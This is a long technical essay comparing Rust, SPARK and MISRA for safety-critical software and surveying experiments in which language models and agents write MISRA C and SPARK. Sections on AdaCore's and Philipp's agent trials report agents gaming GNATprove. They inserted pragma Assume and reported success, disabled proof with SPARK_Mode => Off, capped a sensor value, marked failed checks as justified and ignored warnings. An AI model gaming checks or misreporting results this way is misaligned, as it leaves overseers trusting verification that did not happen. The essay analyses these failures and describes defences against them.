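The compiler rejects the program because the message is destroyed at the end of the first line while `readings` still refers to it. As in C++, the fix is to give the message a name, but no one had to write a rule about loops or run a separate checker to find the error.

Safe Rust, all Rust code outside `unsafe` blocks, also rules out null references, reads of uninitialised variables and data races. The compiler usually can't tell whether an array index will be in range, so it inserts a run-time check. If the check fails, the program panics, which stops the current thread or the whole program, depending on the settings.

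### What safe Rust accepts

The Rust compiler accepts this function, in which a `u8` is an integer from 0 to 255:

```rust
fn raise_level(level: u8, step: u8) -> u8 {
    level + step
}
```

If a caller passes 200 and 100 to a Rust function that adds two `u8` values, a debug build panics, while a release build wraps round by default and returns 44. Neither outcome is undefined behaviour, so the compiler is not allowed to delete an overflow guard the way C compilers do. But the delivered program may still behave differently from the one engineers tested.

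GNATprove reports the problem in the SPARK version before anyone runs it:

```ada
type Byte is range 0 .. 255;

function Raise_Level (Level, Step : Byte) return Byte is (Level + Step);
--  range check might fail
```

The precondition `Level <= 255 - Step` makes the function provable.

SAE International's *Safety and Cybersecurity Recommendations for the Use of the Rust Language* (2026) is a recommended practice for cars and aircraft. *Writing Rust Code incl. Coding Guidelines*, from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software, requires overflow checks in release builds. An overflow then causes a panic instead of producing a wrong number, but a panic may be no better in a controller that has to keep running. SAE therefore requires each project to define how it handles panics.

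S-CORE's approach is to use only functions that return an error value. Rust has one for this case, `level.checked_add(step)`, but the programmer still has to decide how to handle an overflow and can easily choose a misleading default such as zero.

Rust doesn't catch logic errors either. The earlier SPARK example that confused `Max` with `Min` would compile in Rust, and standard Rust has no contracts for a prover to check it against.

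The Rust compiler also doesn't calculate response times. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium points out that a scheduler written in another language lies outside Rust's guarantees. Rust helps a little with timing, because a program built without a memory allocator can't contain hidden dynamic allocation, so its execution times are easier to bound. Rust programs can normally start new threads at any time, so a team that wants the predictability of the Ravenscar profile has to impose similar limits itself.

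### What an unsafe block permits

Software that controls hardware needs operations that the borrow checker can't verify. This code writes to a hardware register:

```rust
let port = 0x4002_0014 as *mut u32;
// SAFETY: address of output register A in the processor manual
unsafe { port.write_volatile(1); }
```

*MISRust* (Molz, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) explains that `unsafe` leaves the borrow checker on and permits five extra operations: following a raw pointer, calling an unsafe function, using a global variable that can change, implementing an unsafe trait (an interface whose promises the compiler can't check) and reading a field of a union.

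The operations that Rust permits only in `unsafe` blocks can reintroduce use-after-free errors and data races. A mistake in an `unsafe` block can also corrupt data that safe code relies on, so the fault may appear far from its cause.

The comment works rather like a MISRA deviation record. SAE requires such a comment for each unsafe block, and Clippy, Rust's standard tool for extra checks, can report a block that lacks one. But Clippy can't check whether 0x40020014 is the right address.

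### How much of MISRA still applies

MISRA compared its own rules with Rust in 2025, in Addendum 6 to MISRA C:2025. The addendum considers each guideline separately for safe and unsafe Rust but, as Molz and colleagues complain, gives no code examples or reasons. The Rust Project's *Establish a Spot for Safety-Critical Lints in Clippy* reports a count based on it, though the count isn't MISRA's own:

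| MISRA C:2025 guidelines | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 223 |
| Directly applicable to Rust | 68 |
| Already checked by the compiler or Clippy | 13 |
| In need of a new check | about 50 |

About 70% of the guidelines therefore don't apply to Rust. Similarly, AdaCore says that well over half of MISRA C doesn't apply to SPARK. Many guidelines only ban C features or library functions that the other language doesn't have.

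Two studies have done the same for MISRA C++:2023. Molz and colleagues read all 179 guidelines and judged whether the reason for each still holds in Rust. Werner and Wübbeke (2026) tested the rules by trying to break them in small Rust programs. Their slides, *Von Regelprüfung zu Spracherzwingung*, come from a project with Volkswagen's infotainment subsidiary.

| | Molz and colleagues | Werner and Wübbeke |
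|---|---|---|
| Rules that apply to Rust | 111, plus 11 that need rewording | 138 |
| Rules that still need checking in safe Rust | 22 (20%) | 33 (24%) |
| Rules that still need checking in unsafe Rust | 58 (52%) | 72 (52%) |

The studies agree closely on how many rules are left to check in unsafe Rust, though they classify the rules differently. Werner and Wübbeke report that the compiler enforces 96 rules in safe Rust and none in unsafe Rust, whereas Molz and colleagues find that 53 rules hold even in unsafe Rust. Most of this difference is a matter of labelling, because Werner and Wübbeke also list 63 rules that their unsafe code could not break. An unsafe block more than doubles the number of rules that a team has to check.

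Werner and Wübbeke found no tool to check 34 of their 72 rules. They also report that more than half the code in some common hardware libraries for Rust is unsafe. The compiler therefore gives the least protection to device drivers, where a mistake can be particularly dangerous.

Some rules are hard to check even in safe Rust. The Rust Project says that Clippy can't easily detect recursion yet, although MISRA C has banned recursion for decades and tools for C can look for it.

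In *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?* (LeVasseur, 2026), an engineer who builds mobile robots says that the Rust compiler now does roughly 90% of the checks the team used to run with external tools. The mapping studies suggest 70% to 80% for safe Rust. These figures are shares of rules or checks, and the rules that remain may account for a larger or smaller share of faults.

### Qualified compilers and missing tools

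*An Empirical Study of Rust-Specific Bugs in the rustc Compiler* (2025) warns that bugs in the official compiler, rustc, can weaken Rust's guarantees. Safety projects therefore want a qualified compiler. The best known is Ferrocene, which TÜV SÜD has certified for use up to the top levels, ASIL D and SIL 4. According to Eclipse S-CORE's *Certification*, qualification evidence covers only an exact version of the tool, a particular target processor and particular settings.

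A program needs more than a certified compiler to reach the compiler's safety level. Eclipse S-CORE's *Rust Readiness for Safety-Critical Components* (2026) records the project's March 2026 decision to approve Rust for components up to ASIL B. The certified compiler, Ferrocene, cost about 25 euros per user per month. Much of Rust's core library was already certified for ASIL B, but the project still had to pay to extend that certificate and to qualify the tool that measures test coverage. The approval applied only to Ferrocene on the QNX 8 operating system.

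For aviation's level A, a team also needs MC/DC coverage. The Rust developers removed early MC/DC support from rustc because nobody had committed to maintaining it. According to LeVasseur, companies are now organising to bring it back. The Rust Project's 2026 plan, *Safety-Critical Rust*, concentrates on ASIL A and B, SIL 1 and 2, and aviation's level C.

The Consortium, which the Rust Foundation runs with companies in the field, rates compliance with the car standard ISO 26262 as "achievable with moderate additional effort". It hasn't finished its assessments for aviation or industrial equipment. The Consortium is also writing coding guidelines for Rust. S-CORE had hoped for a first version in mid-2026, but its guidance describes them as unfinished and gives the end of 2026 as the goal. In the meantime, S-CORE relies mainly on the SAE document.

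### Products in use

LeVasseur interviewed engineers at companies that already sell safety-related products written in Rust. One company makes mobile robots certified to SIL 2, and another supplies software that analyses brain activity in intensive care units. The Rust Project says that teams are also shipping Rust at ASIL B, an automotive safety level, but it doesn't name them.

At the lowest safety level, an architect at a carmaker can use any published Rust library, as long as the team prepares it for production. At higher levels, teams usually rewrite such libraries or do without them. An engineering lead in aerospace described a stricter custom, that "we must own all the code ourselves". Most libraries expect the latest compiler, which makes it hard for teams that keep an old one for stability to use them. An engineer at one carmaker said that finding older versions is very time-consuming.

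There is little evidence about Rust in aircraft and even less about Rust in trains. LeVasseur's interviews covered aerospace but included no example of certified Rust in flight, and they didn't cover rail. Molz and colleagues expect Rust to complement C and C++ for now, mostly by replacing small components. NVIDIA introduced SPARK the same way.

### Does Rust need its own MISRA?

The Rust guideline writers disagree about whether to follow MISRA or CERT, a set of secure coding standards. In *MISRA vs CERT*, a post on their discussion page, rcseacord writes that "One of these is correct, and the other is MISRA" and argues that CERT's rules are designed to improve existing code. S-CORE summarises the wider complaint that MISRA bans too much, keeps outdated rules and creates work without clear benefits. But even rcseacord concedes that companies have successfully used MISRA as a defence in court.

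Another contributor, ah801, in *As an software engineer, I need to be able to sell rust*, describes the practical problem of having no agreed set of rules for Rust. An engineer on a SIL 1 project in C++ can tell the safety assessors that the code follows MISRA C++ and that a certified checker enforces it, but can't make an equivalent claim for Rust. This is a good reason to agree on a set of rules, but it doesn't show that they should resemble MISRA's.

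Companies that sell MISRA checkers would gain from a MISRA standard for Rust. Perforce's *How to Address Functional Safety with Rust* argues that subsets still matter even when a language is designed to be safe. Rozenau of Parasoft calls Addendum 6 a foundational step towards guidelines for Rust. *C, Rust, C-rusted and MISRA for safe and secure embedded software* (Bagnara, Bagnara and colleagues, 2025) discusses a possible MISRA Rust but also promotes C-rusted, which is meant to give standard C the same guarantees as Rust so that companies can migrate gradually.

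Rust already has a subset, which resolves part of the disagreement. A programmer can put `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a library, and the compiler will reject any unsafe block in it. This works much like a Ravenscar directive, although it doesn't cover other libraries that the code calls. The rules still missing mostly concern panics, arithmetic, recursion and the contents of unsafe blocks, and SAE's document already deals with many of them. It uses MISRA's "required" and "advisory" categories and calls for written reasons when a team departs from a required rule.

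A long list of style rules would be harder to justify, because few MISRA C rules predicted faults in the studies by Boogerd and Moonen. There is little evidence either way for Rust. Werner and Wübbeke say research is still needed to compare defect rates between Rust and C or C++ in production projects, controlling for team skill and code age.

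## Experiments with language models writing MISRA C and SPARK

No company would pay its engineers to write the same program hundreds of times, but a language model can do so cheaply. Researchers have used this to test how well models follow MISRA rules and write SPARK. Most of the experiments are small, and none compares fault rates in finished products. They also use three different standards of success:

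| Result | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code passes a rule checker | The tool found no violation of the rules it checks | The program may crash, give wrong answers or break a rule in a way the tool missed |
| GNATprove proves the absence of run-time errors | No input causes an overflow, an invalid index or a similar failure | The program may give wrong answers |
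| GNATprove proves a full contract | The code does what the contract states | The contract may state the wrong thing |

To find a mistake of the last kind, someone has to compare the contract with the requirements or test the program against something independent.

### Chatbots asked for full compliance

In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots to write a C++ program that computes checksums and is "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. A checksum is a number calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect corruption. Umer generated one program per chatbot and checked each against the 2008 edition of the standard with PC-lint Plus, a commercial analyser.

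| Chatbot | Lines | Violations | Did it compile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations didn't compile. But the totals make the code look worse than it was. Two lines of test code account for 16 of ChatGPT's 18 violations. One of those lines fills an array with eight byte values, and the checker reported 12 improper conversions there, although every value fits. Of the other two violations, one was of an advisory rule, and ChatGPT fixed the other when Umer pointed it out.

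*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026) reports a similar test in C from December 2025, in which six tools each attempted two tasks three times. The easier task was CRC16, a common checksum. The harder one was COBS, an encoding that removes every zero byte from a message so that a zero can mark its end. COBS needs careful handling of pointers and buffers. Both prompts required full MISRA C compliance, and PC-lint Plus checked all 36 programs against the 2012 edition.

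| Tool | Average violations, CRC16 | Average violations, COBS | COBS programs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3 of 3, one after a correction |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |

The report gives Gemini's version as 3 Pro in one place and 2.0 Flash in another, so it is unclear which model produced those results.

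On COBS, Claude had the fewest rule violations but the most broken programs. Two of its three encoders added extra zeros, the byte that the encoding is meant to remove. With three runs per tool this could be chance, but it shows that code can nearly satisfy a rule checker and still not work.

Of the 132 COBS violations, 68 were of the rule that a function should have only one exit. Öztop treats this as a safety failure, but a project following the 2025 edition could ignore those 68, because that edition doesn't apply the rule by default. Three violations of Rule 18.1, which forbids moving a pointer outside its array, are far more worrying. They were in decoders, which the prompt hadn't asked for and only ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot wrote.

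### Short lists of rules, and training on a checker's results

*Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* describes a larger experiment with 26 C++ tasks, 20 runs per condition and four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, all from 2025. With an ordinary prompt, the models produced 23 to 29 violations of MISRA C++:2023 per KLOC. Umer's five programs had about 490 per KLOC, but the two rates can't be compared directly because Umer's programs were checked against a different MISRA edition and came mostly from older models.

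The researchers then added a list of the three, five or ten rules that each model broke most often. This cut violations by 44% to 83%, and brought GPT-5 and o3 down to between 3.9 and 4.5 violations per thousand lines of code. Violations of unlisted rules also fell.

One advisory rule dominated the original counts. It discourages the built-in names for integer types:

```cpp
int count = 0;            /* Offending */
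std::int32_t count = 0;   /* Compliant */
```

The compliant version has the same size on every processor, which is useful, but it can overflow just as easily. Much of the improvement may therefore come from renaming types. The lists also significantly reduced the share of programs that passed their tests in two cases, GPT-4.1 with three rules and o3 with ten.

In *CertiCoder*, Gou, Yao and colleagues changed the model rather than the prompt. They ran a MISRA checker on generated C programs and used the results to contrast code that obeys a particular rule with code that breaks it. They then trained small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 model, to prefer the compliant code. The test problems came from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Before training, hardly any of the programs were both compliant and correct. Afterwards, the share reached what they call "measurable" levels.

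### When generated code outscores the engineers

A model that learns to satisfy a checker also learns what the checker misses. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and the car supplier AUMOVIO present the best evidence of this in *Generation and Verification* (2026). They tested models on 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production code. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, Amazon Nova Pro, and Qwen3-32B with and without extra training on the company's code. The checkers looked for text patterns inspired by MISRA and AUTOSAR rules, so they couldn't establish compliance with either.

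| Violations per function | Generated code | Engineers' code |
|---|---|---|
| C, coding patterns | 1.22 to 1.80 | 2.45 |
| C, architecture patterns | 0.54 to 1.84 | 2.20 |
| C++, coding patterns | 1.25 to 2.88 | 0.84 |
| C++, architecture patterns | 0.02 to 0.24 | 0.06 |

In C, every model beat the engineers whose code was already in production vehicles. Zinovyeva and colleagues looked at the programs and concluded that the generated code wasn't really better. The models added defensive checks almost everywhere, like this one:

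```c
uint16_t read_level(const sensor_t *s)
{
    if (s == NULL)
    {
        return 0U;
    }
    return s->level;
}
```

The engineers often left out such a check because every caller already guaranteed a valid pointer. A pattern checker can't analyze the callers, so it counted each omission as a violation. The redundant branches take up memory and make execution times harder to calculate. They can also do harm by returning a zero that looks like a real reading, as the `Average` function did earlier. The engineers had the best coding score on the C++ rules, which put more weight on the company's own conventions.

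Nobody compiled or tested the generated functions in this comparison, so it can't show how many of them worked. In a two-week pilot, nine AUMOVIO developers used the system on their own projects. One said its code always followed the rules, five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never. They chose the checking tool as their most-used slightly more often than the generating and editing tools, and some ran it on human-written code.

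### Proving generated C

Formal verification is much harder to pass with superficial patterns. In *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* (2025), Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues asked ten models to write three real safety-critical vehicle modules, using four styles of prompt. They collected 800 programs for each module and tried to verify that each program did what it should.

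The success rate was 68% for one module (540 out of 800), 7% for another (59) and 6% for the last (46). The average, 27%, is not close to any of them. A single benchmark score can hide this kind of variation, so a manager would need to know which of the three modules the company's own code resembles.

The researchers also checked the programs, with an industrial static analyser and by hand, against requirements that a proof of functional correctness doesn't cover. The usual failures were variables with too wide a scope and programs that read an input or wrote an output more than once. Repeated reads matter in a vehicle because another task may change the value between them, so two parts of one calculation could use different values for the speed.

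None of these MISRA and C experiments used a model released in 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The problem with pattern checkers, though, doesn't depend on the model's age.

### Filling in SPARK annotations

Results for SPARK cover models from 2024 to mid-2026. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, built a tool called Marmaragan around the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They created 71 tasks by deleting assertions and loop annotations in various ways from 16 programs that GNATprove could already prove. The model had to put back enough of them for the proof to succeed, without changing what the program does.

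| What the researchers deleted | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| One assertion | 7 | 7 |
| The last invariant of one loop | 22 | 14 |
| The last invariant of every loop | 12 | 6 |
| All annotations in the program | 14 | 5 |
| All annotations in one loop | 16 | 4 |

The tool solved 36 of 71 tasks (50.7%), counting a task as solved if the tool succeeded in any of five settings, each of which allowed up to 12 attempts. The best single settings solved 24 tasks, and repeat runs of them solved 25 and 26. A user who ran the tool once could therefore expect it to solve about a third of such tasks.

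Memorization can't explain most of GPT-4o's result, although some of the programs might have been in its training data. The model solved 16 of the 36 tasks (44%) that came from software published after its training data ended, compared with 57% of the other tasks.

In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and must write code that a prover accepts. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a post on an Ada forum, describes how a hobbyist added 26 SPARK tasks to an existing benchmark for other languages. The hobbyist ran Qwen3-Coder, a 2025 model with 30 billion parameters, on a desktop computer.

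With five attempts per task and GNATprove's messages as feedback, the model solved none of the 26 tasks. It wrote a sound loop invariant in 22 of them, but always failed to initialise an array as SPARK requires. The hobbyist then added a short description of the right technique in plain English and improved it over several rounds, after which the model solved 25 of the tasks.

The hobbyist warns against reading too much into this. One good prompt with no further rounds was enough for 19 of the 25. Four more depended on text written for earlier work. Some of the tasks closely resembled ones the text already covered, and without them the scores are 15 and 21 out of 22. Still, the jump from zero suggests that the model's main problem was one missing fact about SPARK. A low score on a rarely used language may reflect such gaps more than a model's ability to reason about programs.

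### AdaCore's agents, March to August 2026

An agent is a language model that can run tools such as a compiler or a prover and act on the results. In 2026, AdaCore's staff published five accounts of agents working on SPARK, without naming the models. AdaCore gains from good results, but it reported several failures and released code from most of the projects.

AdaCore's *Migrating C to Ada SPARK with Agentic AI* (March 2026) describes a partial translation of curl, a widely used C program for transferring data. For a file of 200 to 500 lines, an agent took 10 to 30 minutes and cost a few cents. The summary lists nine units with nothing left to prove, but a diagram marks one of them as "proof pending". Files that rely on function pointers or a lot of memory allocation needed human guidance or a redesign.

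AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes an April trial in which product manager Tony Aiello asked an agent to translate part of a US Air Force research system for coordinating drones from C++ into SPARK. The agent quickly produced about a thousand lines of working code. When Aiello asked it to prove the absence of run-time errors, it proved almost nothing and marked the failed checks as justified. Aiello then worked with the agent on and off for two weeks to complete the proof.

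The agent had written code with more than ten levels of nesting, which gave the provers too much to process at once. It had also copied general number types from the C++, so the provers had no limits on the values. The only fact about sine available to the provers was that it lies between −1 and 1, and Aiello had to add a more precise one as an unproved axiom.

The original C++ also had bugs. It could calculate that a sensor covered an area of nearly infinite or even negative width, and the agent copied this mistake into its translation. Tests that compared the two versions couldn't reveal it because both gave the same wrong answer. The failed proof led Aiello to the bugs. An engineer translating by hand would probably have noticed and fixed them earlier, so the agent's lack of understanding made the prover look unusually useful.

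By May, an agent could repair old proofs. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes one such repair. Ochem, AdaCore's chief product officer, had proved some memory operations seven years earlier, but newer provers no longer accepted the proofs. Ochem expected the repair to take several days, but an agent did it in about an hour. The specifications and most of the reasoning were already in the code, so this was easier than writing a proof from scratch.

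Aiello had meanwhile turned the lessons from April into a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads before it starts work. In AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (July 2026), an agent using the skill took about four hours to prove by itself that the code estimating a simulated rover's position had no run-time errors. The code was full of the floating-point arithmetic that had caused trouble in April. The proof holds only while the estimates stay within generous limits. Aiello and the agent tried to prove that they always would, but gave up after several attempts. The program now checks the estimates as it runs and switches the navigation off if they go outside the limits.

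In AdaCore's *memcp* (August 2026), an agent wrote all the code for a program that stores notes from earlier AI sessions. Aiello reviewed the work, which took just over a week of part-time effort. GNATprove proved the absence of run-time errors in the SPARK code without any `pragma Assume` or justified checks.

The remaining mistakes were mostly at the boundary with C. The program uses a database written in C, whose function `Changes` returns the number of rows that the program has just altered. The agent declared it as an ordinary SPARK function, which always gives the same answer for the same input. With similar declarations for the rest of the database, GNATprove could accept reasoning like this:

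```ada
Before := Changes (Db);
Delete_Old_Notes (Db);
After := Changes (Db);
pragma Assert (Before = After);   --  proved, but false
```

GNATprove's warnings can be a sign of a wrong declaration, but the agent had ignored 148 of them. Aiello had to explain how to describe the database's hidden state.

Aiello also ran the new program alongside the original Python version and compared their answers. A wrong setting had distorted most of the numerical summaries that the program uses to search its notes. The SPARK proof was unaffected because a poor search result isn't a run-time error.

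### Philipp's 77,700 lines

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) reports the largest experiment, in which agents wrote and proved security software at secunet, a German security company. The software includes encryption, secure web and VPN connections, and a messaging program that runs without an ordinary operating system. Philipp switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality.

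The agent wrote tests and contracts first, then the code with its loop invariants and ghost code. It ran the tests and GNATprove, sorted failed checks by probable cause, and tried simple remedies such as narrower types before giving the provers more time. It followed a skill file that grew after every project. Philipp chose the overall design and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for the supervised work.

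GNATprove proved all 49,280 verification conditions. What they establish varies a great deal:

| Software | KLOC | Conditions | What GNATprove proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33.1 | 34,820 | Full function for the hash functions, AES and the X25519 key exchange; mostly just no run-time errors for the rest |
| Certificate authority | 17.3 | 2,696 | Correct parsing of messages; otherwise no run-time errors |
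| Secure web connection and messaging | 15.0 | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
| VPN connection | 6.7 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| SSH remote login | 3.8 | 1,190 | No run-time errors |
| Hash map, a lookup table | 1.8 | 5,039 | Full function |

All of the newer encryption methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, are in the "no run-time errors" group, as is every communication protocol apart from the parsing. The hash map accounts for a tenth of the conditions, but a person wrote its code and contracts. The total of 49,280 conditions is an impressive amount of routine proof for an agent to get through, but it doesn't show how much of the software is known to be correct.

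Two conditions were beyond the automatic provers. For these, the agent wrote proofs in Isabelle, an interactive prover that checks every step.

### How much supervision it saved

Philipp estimates that the approach takes 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate is based on one program, an implementation of FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant encryption method. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable implementation and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, which is 40 times less. Including the time for review and for building the skill file lowers the ratio to about 20.

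Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only", with good reason. An experienced engineer supervised the agent, while a beginner did the work by hand, and an expert might have needed much less than six weeks. The ratio also counts only people's hours, although the agent's fees were small. FrodoKEM and two other projects took a total of 150 euros in fees and 16 hours of supervision.

Only a very large error in the estimated saving would make it unimportant. But the saving applies to proving the absence of run-time errors, where the language determines what to prove. Someone still has to check that a cryptographic program follows its published standard, and the FrodoKEM case shows that this check was necessary.

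### Defects that the proofs missed

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, which pack different numbers of bits into each coefficient of a message. The agent's encoder always used two bits, which is right only for the smallest size. Every proof succeeded because the wrong number of bits causes no overflow or invalid index. The encoder also matched the official test values for the smallest size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

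The defect in SSH was harder to find. After two computers connect, each derives encryption keys from the shared secret K, a hash H of their opening exchange, and a letter X that identifies the key. The standard fixes the order in which the program must join these values before hashing them:

```text
Standard:  HASH(K || H || X || session_id)
Agent:     HASH(K || X || H || session_id)
```

The program made the same swap every time, so two copies of it would have worked with each other. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent program, also worked because that stage doesn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted message failed.

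A contract stating the correct order would have exposed the swap, but the agent also wrote the contracts and could have misread the standard there. The same risk applies to the agent's tests, which Philipp did not audit separately. Programs written by other people are a better check, as long as they don't share the mistake.

Encryption code can leak a secret key if it runs slightly faster for some keys than for others, even when every answer is correct. GNATprove also doesn't check timing, so Philipp measured it with two other tools and made the agent's work fail if they found a leak. Those tools examine particular runs and can miss a leak that a different input would reveal.

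### How agents got round the checks

Agents used most of the same escape hatches as human engineers. In the first version of ML-KEM, another quantum-resistant method, Philipp's agent couldn't prove some conditions, so it inserted `pragma Assume` to make the prover accept them without proof and reported success. Philipp found this in review and changed the skill file to forbid it. The agent complied, but later marked code `SPARK_Mode => Off` in many places, which removed that code from the proof.

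Philipp calls this specification gaming, meaning that the agent satisfied the measure of success without doing the task. A complete ban on `SPARK_Mode => Off` wasn't practical, because code that opens network connections has to be outside SPARK. Philipp therefore relied on written instructions and human review.

On the rover project, the agent capped a gyroscope reading without a good reason, which let GNATprove prove that the value was in range. This is closer to token compliance than the justified checks in the drone software, because the cap looks like ordinary code. AdaCore reports that the agent removed the cap when Aiello objected, and then found a proper proof. By contrast, the agent may have ignored the warnings in the notes program because it did not recognise what they meant.

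These accounts don't include a count of how often agents took such shortcuts, so their rate can't be compared with the one for iFACTS. Four months after the trouble with the drone software, the notes program needed no assumptions or justified checks. Better models, a better skill file and easier code could each explain part of the difference.

The hobbyist who added SPARK to the vericoding benchmark set up the test program to reject any answer that contains `pragma Assume` or `SPARK_Mode => Off`. The program also rejects any answer for which GNATprove performed no checks, because an empty proof has no failures and had once been counted as a success.

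## Which lessons carry over to AI-written code

Some computer scientists want to require proof before AI-written code is used. In the simplest version of the proposal, a team accepts such code only if it is in a restricted language and passes an automatic checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI should be free to work fast as long as it proves its work. A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs, with a small core, called the kernel, that checks every step.

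*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends the idea from code to whole AI systems and requires three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model can leave things out, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. A SPARK proof has the same parts on a small scale, with assumptions about the language and hardware as the world model, contracts as the specification, and GNATprove as the verifier.

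In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people still have to check the definitions, the model and the prover. The proposal depends on six premises, some much better supported than others.

### A check holds whoever wrote the code

A prover works only from the code and its contracts, so a proof that an index stays in range is equally valid whether a language model or an engineer wrote the code. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

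People can review AI-written proofs without reading every line. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the software behind Signal, a messaging service. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. Reviewers need to read only those 26,000 lines, about 0.4% of the total.

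However, people used to infer more from a proof than had been proved. Keles observes that when researchers announced a verified compiler, others assumed the proved property wasn't trivial, because the work was hard and the researchers' reputations depended on it. An agent can prove a trivial property in minutes and has no reputation to lose. A clean MISRA report may similarly be weaker evidence of quality when a model wrote the code. The models at AUMOVIO got better scores than its engineers by adding redundant checks, and the studies that linked a few MISRA rules to faults used code written by people.

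The remedy is to infer only the property that was verified. Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to name the properties instead. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Bhargavan, who works on verified open-source libraries, likewise tells users what was verified, against which specification and on what assumptions. With that limit, the premise is sound for proofs, but it is much weaker for rule checkers, whose results mean less when the code's author has changed.

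### Labour was the main barrier, and AI removes it

Outside SPARK, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks.

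The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic turned each test into a statement that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote proofs for Rocq, another proof assistant. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 for each machine instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

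Formal proof now takes less labour in mathematics too. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which a community of mathematicians had been formalising since 2024.

AI has also reduced the work of moving existing code into a stricter language, which was one of the main obstacles to adopting SPARK. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was written in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists a series of crashes and leaks caused by memory errors and says the team wanted to prevent them systematically instead of fixing them one at a time. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it.

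*Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), another Russian news report, says that Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year. The result passed all the existing tests on six platforms, but the team later found 19 regressions (things that had worked before the translation and no longer did), which it says it has fixed.

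Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asked why anyone should rely on those tests to check a million lines that no person had reviewed, when they had missed so many bugs in the old version. *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), a Chinese news report from 机器之心, quotes the question. The Rust compiler partly answers it by catching many of the memory errors that the tests missed. But the compiler doesn't catch mistakes in logic, and the 19 regressions show that the tests didn't catch all of those either.

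Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, doubts that the work was finished. By 27 July, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a stable release, and the number of open change requests from its bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The Rust version evidently worked, since Claude Code was already using it by then. But some of those requests were presumably waiting for a person, which suggests that the work had shifted from writing code to deciding which changes to accept.

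Making proofs easier to write also doesn't help if nobody uses them. Hansen (2026) argues in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* that working engineers have to know that provably correct code is possible and be comfortable enough with it to ask for it. AI still doesn't supply a certified compiler or a safety assessor's approval. There is strong evidence that AI has removed most of the labour of writing proofs, but not that labour was the only thing keeping companies from using them.

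### A team can ban exemptions

A script can easily reject any program that contains `pragma Assume`, but banning every exemption is much harder. Philipp had to allow code outside SPARK for network connections, and the Bun port has about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering roughly 4% of its code.

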